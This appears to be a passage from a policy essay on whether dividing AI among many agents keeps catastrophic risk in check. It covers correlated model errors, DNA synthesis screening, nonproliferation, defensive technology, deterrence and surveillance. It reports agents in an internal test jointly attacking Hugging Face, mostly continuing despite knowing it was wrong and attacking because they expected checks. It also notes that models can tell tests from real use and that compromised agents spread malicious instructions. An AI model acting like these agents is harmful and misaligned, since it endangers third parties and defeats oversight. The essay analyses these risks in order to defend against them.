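Nobody has to attack at all for small acts to add up to a catastrophe. Bostrom defines a Type-2b vulnerability as a level of technology at which a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. (The definition assumes the semi-anarchic default condition.)

His example is a worse version of global warming. He cites forecasts that temperatures will rise by about 3 to 4.5°C by 2100 if people do nothing significant to reduce emissions. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the rise might have been 15 or 20°C. No driver or power company could have caused this alone, so the limit on the harm any one agent can cause would have held throughout the disaster.

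The motives also differ from those in the easy-nukes story. Here the danger comes from ordinary wishes for money or convenience, which almost everyone has. Driving wouldn't threaten the climate if only one person in a million wanted to drive. Making sure that very few agents are malicious would therefore do nothing to prevent this kind of danger.

Dividing ownership among many agents can give each of them a reason to do harm that a single owner would avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action brings whoever takes it a benefit worth 1 but does damage worth 50, spread equally over all owners. A single owner of everything would bear all the damage and wouldn't take the action. Each of ten equal owners would bear damage worth 5 from its own action, so it wouldn't act either. Each of a hundred would bear only 0.5, so it would come out ahead by acting. If all hundred acted, each would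 gain 1 and suffer damage worth 50.

An obedient AI agent that considered only its owner's profit would make the same choice, perhaps thousands of times a day. The hundred owners could all do better by agreeing not to act, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement. Bostrom's example is imaginary, and it isn't clear which activities of AI agents would be damaging enough to resemble it. Still, fragmentation helps least in this case, because each agent's small share is the reason it ignores the damage.

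### How much would real diversity help?

Defenders of fragmentation can fairly reply that much of the evidence on pooling and shared failure comes from agents that were too similar. Agents with different models, owners and instructions would be less likely to pursue the same goal, trust one another or fail at the same time.

The threshold model supports this reply as long as the threshold cost is high. The table extends the earlier comparison of a hundred agents to years 0 and 1. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to do global harm, either independently of the others or, if they share one base model, all together. The table assumes that willing agents always find one another.

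| Year | Willing agents needed | Chance of enough, if independent | Chance of enough, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 63% | 1% |

Diversity makes the world about three times safer in year 0, when five agents have to agree. If a thousand agents had split the same resources, the act would have needed fifty willing ones. The chance of finding that many would have been practically zero among independent agents, but still 1 per cent among agents that shared a model. By year 1, when two agents are enough, diversity already makes the world less safe. Diversity is therefore a good defence only when an act requires many agents to pool their resources.

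Separation also helps when incidents spread from agent to agent, for instance when a compromised agent passes a malicious instruction to others. In a model by Nagaraj and Lee, if each incident sets off an average of 0.9 others, every original incident leads to an average of ten in total, including itself. Splitting the agents into two isolated groups halves the 0.9 to 0.45 and reduces the total to fewer than two. If each incident set off an average of 1.5 others, incidents would multiply without limit, but two isolated groups would reduce that average to 0.75 and the total to four. This benefit depends on the groups staying isolated, and OpenAI's test agents did not stay isolated.

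Real diversity may be hard to obtain, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 open-weight models from five families to see how often two models would accept the same false claim. One set of tests used the models' internal activity instead of their answers. In these tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

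The improvement is small because shared mistakes also depend on how many mistakes each model makes. When two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, the share they both accept is 4 per cent if their errors are independent, 9.8 per cent if the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2 per cent if it is 0.26. Reducing each model's error rate to 15 per cent while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower the overlap to 6.8 per cent. A more accurate monitor can therefore reduce shared mistakes more than one from a different family.

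Choosing different suppliers may not bring much diversity either. Ross and colleagues compared 21 pairs of models and found that having the same provider made no significant difference to how alike they behaved, but more capable models were more alike. With so few pairs, they could easily have missed a modest effect of the provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agree more often when they're wrong. Two models in that study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, have no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. If this pattern continues, agents could become more alike as models improve, even if more companies sell them.

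Agents may also become more alike when they can gain from it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models made much more uniform choices than people did, even when they had nothing to gain by matching. It criticises the idea that several partly different models are enough protection, because that idea overlooks how agents adjust to incentives. A group that looked diverse in testing might therefore behave much more uniformly if its members could gain by coordinating.

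The best evidence that a varied group is still worth having comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark that gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, and when models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

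Whether that helps depends on how people use the answers. If the agents vote, the one that sees the problem will often lose. If a single warning is enough to start an investigation, a varied group will miss very little. But 15 agents that often disagree will produce many false alarms, and somebody will have to work out which warnings are right.

Agents with different owners may provide more protection than agents built on different models, because an owner who would be hurt by an attack has a reason to want a warning. If one of the 1,200 agents in July had been working for Hugging Face, its instructions might have given it a reason to report the others. It might still have said nothing, since most of the agents that recognised the attack as wrong carried on with it.

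## What could keep the limit in place?

Honest owners and varied models wouldn't protect the world from one agent with enough resources to cause a catastrophe by itself. The most direct remedy is to ensure that causing one takes more resources than any agent has. Some proposals do this by withholding what an attacker needs, and others by improving defences. The rest focus on the attackers, who may hold back if they expect to fail. The police may also stop attackers before they act.

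### Refusing to sell the ingredients

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and biologists often order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If every supplier refuses to sell to an attacker, having more money does little to help.

In a test that UNMC (the University of Nebraska Medical Center) dates to October 2023, MIT researchers found that DNA suppliers rarely refused their orders. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) describe ordering pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus or the poison ricin from 38 suppliers, with the knowledge of law enforcement. The customer used a pseudonym, had published nothing in molecular biology and gave the address of a nonprofit with no laboratory.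 Thirty-six suppliers shipped, and only one of them asked for evidence that anybody had authorised the work. In a later test, all eight American suppliers involved sent undisguised pieces of the virus.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that an industry consortium called the study misleading. The consortium said that the companies knew the orders were linked to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the pseudonym, and it doesn't explain the later test, which covered only companies outside the consortium. But it is consistent with what several members told the researchers. They said they had detected the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each piece was legal and harmless by itself, and because they would lose customers to less careful rivals if they held up such orders.

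The DNA would have cost about $3,000, but an attack would take much more than the DNA. Producing an infectious virus from it takes more skill than joining the pieces, and related modern strains have left people with some immunity to the 1918 virus.

Legal duties seem to work better than appeals to conscience. Edison and colleagues report that after France publicised rules on certain pieces of dangerous DNA in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers began using screening tools they had previously turned down even when offered them for free.

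The United States followed with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

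The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover labs, companies or individuals without federal money. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to everyone. Laboratories already own many DNA-making machines and have other ways to alter DNA, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the policy.

Screening also has to work across borders. Edison and colleagues didn't test Chinese suppliers, but they cite an estimate that those suppliers have 40 per cent of the world market. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, which would spread screening without a treaty.

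### Closed models and downloads

AI developers can similarly raise the threshold cost by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by giving only approved users access to the strongest versions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these measures are voluntary. Safety tests have also become less reliable because models can now often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer might release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability.

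Rules about releasing models don't cover how companies use them internally, which Lawfare considers one of the most serious gaps. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in safeguards and access rules, since neither constrains the people who download them. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cyber skills, restricting access to a new model delays the spread of those skills by about that long. The delay could be longer if developers agreed to hold back particular abilities, but every developer able to produce them would have to agree.

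Fragmentation makes such agreement harder. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Suppose that each developer with some dangerous capability has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of publishing it or losing it to thieves. The chance that it gets out within a year is 23 per cent with five such developers and 92 per cent with fifty. Dividing AI among more developers leaves each with less, but it also makes it harder to keep the threshold cost high.

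### Toner against nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for permanently keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. It bases its proposal on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, and stop smugglers from diverting them. Developers would guard model weights like other sensitive information, and would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. These measures aim to deny terrorists the means to attack rather than to deter them. The proposal reserves deterrence for the great powers, which would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to giving one state dominance.

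Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that terrorists may soon be able to use AI for catastrophic attacks, but thinks nonproliferation would fail. The cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls each year, even as the cost of training the best model rises. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster today may often need only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough, so the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough to put its owner under suspicion.

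In the threshold model, C falls as a capability becomes less expensive. If a capability cost $100 million at first and its cost fell tenfold a year, it would cost $100,000 after three years. Keeping every agent's budget below that cost would then mean cutting each budget a thousandfold, which no plausible division of resources among agents would do.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are a comparable bottleneck for training the most advanced models, and Toner thinks export controls are a realistic way to limit that training. But export controls can't stop someone from running an existing model on eight chips in a basement.

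Toner suggests treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". While only a few companies have a dangerous ability, everyone else can see it coming and prepare, for instance by improving security at power companies or stockpiling protective equipment. Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as do better forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do.

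But the buffer may be too short. The new American DNA policy came 15 months late and won't be fully in force until about 26 months after its deadline. The lag in cyber skills is about a quarter as long. Toner concedes that preparations may come too late if AI advances very fast, or if somebody finds a trick that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. The argument also covers only human misuse, and Toner is less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escape control.

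Both positions support DNA screening, and neither objects to guarding new models for a time. Toner's point about falling costs seems right for any ability that small computers can eventually run, so a strategy that depends on permanently denying access is unlikely to work. But an extra year could matter a great deal if people used it to build the defences she recommends, though a delay doesn't ensure that they will.

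### Defences that work for everybody

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the fullest case for using better defences to keep power divided. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they destroy, and preferring those that don't put anybody in charge. Buterin argues that if attack is easy, a divided world constantly risks either a catastrophe or someone offering protection and then staying in power permanently.

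He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Analysts spot the virus early, and software updates let pocket devices detect it in the air. Filters in most buildings already remove much of it. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease disappears in two months.

Such partial measures could together be enough to end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others. If filters cut that by 40 per cent, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40 per cent, each person would infect 0.72 others on average. A hundred cases would then lead to only about 260 more before the outbreak died out. Earlier detection helps by reducing the number of cases at the start. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak ten days sooner leaves a quarter as many to deal with.

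Clean air protects against natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, and nobody has to identify a culprit for it to work. It also raises the threshold cost, because an attacker would need a pathogen that could still spread through buildings with filtered air. The main difficulty is getting enough people to pay for it. Covid-19 exposed failures in disease monitoring systems, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test to learn from in building better ones.

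In computing, the closest equivalent is AI that finds flaws and helps to repair them before attackers use them, provided that people share and install the fixes. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) also recommends defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to departures from it. It could spot a new attack that nobody has a fix for, but it would also raise false alarms, and every organisation would have to decide how much to let it shut down by itself. *You Can't Export Control the Future* (International Center for Law & Economics) predicts that as open models spread, hardening systems in these ways will matter more than keeping compute from adversaries.

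Buterin has argued elsewhere that strong defence in some fields can make up for an advantage for attack in another. Cannons, for example, made castles much less useful without making conquest easy everywhere. This argument is reasonable when an attacker has to win a war, but not when releasing a pathogen once is enough to cause the harm.

### Expecting to be caught

A world of many powerful agents might also be stable if would-be attackers expected others to catch or stop them before they could benefit. According to a 2026 argument along these lines, an attacker has to stay hidden at every step of a long attack, while defenders need to notice only one step. This reverses the familiar complaint in security that an attacker has to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, defenders will discover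 it about 65 per cent of the time.

Suppose that an attacker gains G if it succeeds and loses L if others stop it, and that they stop it with probability q. Attacking pays only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L, which is the same as q < G/(G + L)

If an agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 10 per cent chance of being caught is enough to remove the temptation. If the loss and the gain are equal, the chance has to be 50 per cent.

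DNA screening shows how this could work with imperfect defences. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 under which more than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a given order, 72 per cent of suppliers would catch it. An attacker who tried five at random would have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one that missed the order, but a 99.8 per cent chance of alerting at least one that caught it. Whether this deters anyone depends on the alerted suppliers telling the police and the police acting quickly. Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless.

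An attacker who doesn't mind dying or going to prison has an L of zero. Under the formula, attacking is then worthwhile for them unless q is exactly 1. Bostrom makes the same point about the apocalyptic residual, for whom deterrence would be inadequate even if every culprit were certain to be caught. Catching someone after they have released a pathogen doesn't undo the release. The only remaining protection is the chance of stopping the attack in time, which can block such people but won't deter them.

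AI agents may be hard to deter too, partly because losing a copy matters little to many of them. In the Hugging Face incident, expecting to be checked led the agents to attack rather than hold back. A much more capable AI might also hide resources where nobody could reach them, or use a weapon nobody had prepared for.

Deterrence can still work on those whose equipment an attacker might use. Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it for catastrophic harm. A laboratory or cloud company would then have a reason to secure its systems even if nothing could deter the attacker. Liability has limits too, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a billion people, and courts can rarely make armies pay.

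### Bostrom's four routes

Bostrom considers four possible ways to stabilise a world in which someone had found an easy method of mass destruction: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, creating extremely effective preventive policing, and creating strong global governance.

Bostrom thinks restricting technological development has limited promise, because stopping it would require an end to invention almost everywhere, which would itself be a disaster. Researchers could still avoid especially dangerous projects and develop protective technologies first. Buterin's programme is similar to this protection-first approach, but adds the condition that the protection shouldn't concentrate power. Bostrom warns that developing protection first only delays the problem if destruction remains easier than protection.

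Changing motives looks equally weak against a method that needs only one user. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause a future catastrophe. If the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, then halving the apocalyptic residual would usually reduce the chance of disaster by only about 7.5 percentage points, within the 5 to 10 per cent that Bostrom considers plausible.

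This approach may be more promising for AI agents, because their developer can correct many copies at once, but it would do little to stop owners from retraining open models to obey them.

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they come in, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an act of mass destruction. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Global governance would also be necessary, because someone could make a deadly pathogen in a country that refused to watch its citizens.

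Bostrom concedes that this has serious dangers, and he doesn't say that people should build it. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unusual beliefs. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a harmful ideology that captured it might never be removed. He notes that one superpower strong enough to impose order on the rest would suffice to prevent devastation. Such dominance would end the division of power that fragmentation is supposed to preserve.

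### Who watches all the agents?

Other measures also need someone who can refuse, inspect or overrule the agents, but they differ greatly in how much power they require.

| Measure | Who needs power over others | What that power covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software fixes, vaccines, clean air | Nobody, unless they are compulsory | Nothing |
| DNA screening | Suppliers and those who certify them | Orders for synthetic DNA |
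| Restricted access to models | Each developer | Use of its own models |
| Permanent nonproliferation | Cooperating states | Chips, model weights and perhaps publication |
| Preventive policing | Every state, or someone able to compel it | Almost everything people do |

Voluntary defences avoid this difficulty best, but they can't be relied on where one careless person is enough to cause the harm. DNA screening needs some authority, though a narrow one. Edison and colleagues recommend a screening system that preserves customers' privacy and could recognise suspicious combinations of orders placed in different countries. Its operators would have some control over orders for a few dangerous sequences, but none over a laboratory's computers, money or other work.

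A narrow authority is possible here because an attacker has to get the DNA from somewhere. The easy-nukes story has no comparable place to check, and an AI model that runs on ordinary computers is closer to that case. If someone could cause a catastrophe with only such a model, the authorities would have to watch nearly everyone who owned a computer.

Supporters of central enforcement reply that its purpose could be limited. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everybody opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. That limit is reasonable in principle, but cameras that film everything also collect the evidence needed to enforce any other rule. A commenter on *How powerful AIs get cheap* hopes that the United States and China would jointly keep dangerous AI from everyone else out of shared self-interest. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state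 actors* describes how people from both countries have discussed a more modest form of cooperation, against misuse by groups that aren't states. Two rivals enforcing the rules together might be less likely to abuse their power than a single enforcer, but everybody else would still have to trust both.

Buterin rejects the freedom label because central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points to the possibility that research funded by major governments caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and to the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. The pandemic's origin is disputed, but the second example doesn't depend on it.

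Buterin accepts that defence may not improve fast enough if very powerful AI is only a few years away. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, approved them every week. The approval would apply to all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't favour a friend or punish one company.

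Compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, so such a cut would undo two to four years of growth. The plan splits the authority as well as limiting it, since no single body could keep the chips running. But any one of the bodies could stop almost all industrial AI in the world, including the AI that defenders use, and might threaten to do so to get its way. The plan deliberately exempts consumer hardware, so it would slow the development of new models much more than the use of dangerous ones already downloaded.

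Anyone who builds such powers also has to decide when to build them. Amodei wants limited rules now, and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger grows, because heavy rules can do damage and provoke a backlash. Bostrom worries that the warning could come only hours or days ahead, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building one in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but admits that its existence could make oppression more likely. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for dangers that grow through smaller disasters, as cyberattacks have so far, but the first clear evidence of a pathogen able to kill a billion people might be its release.
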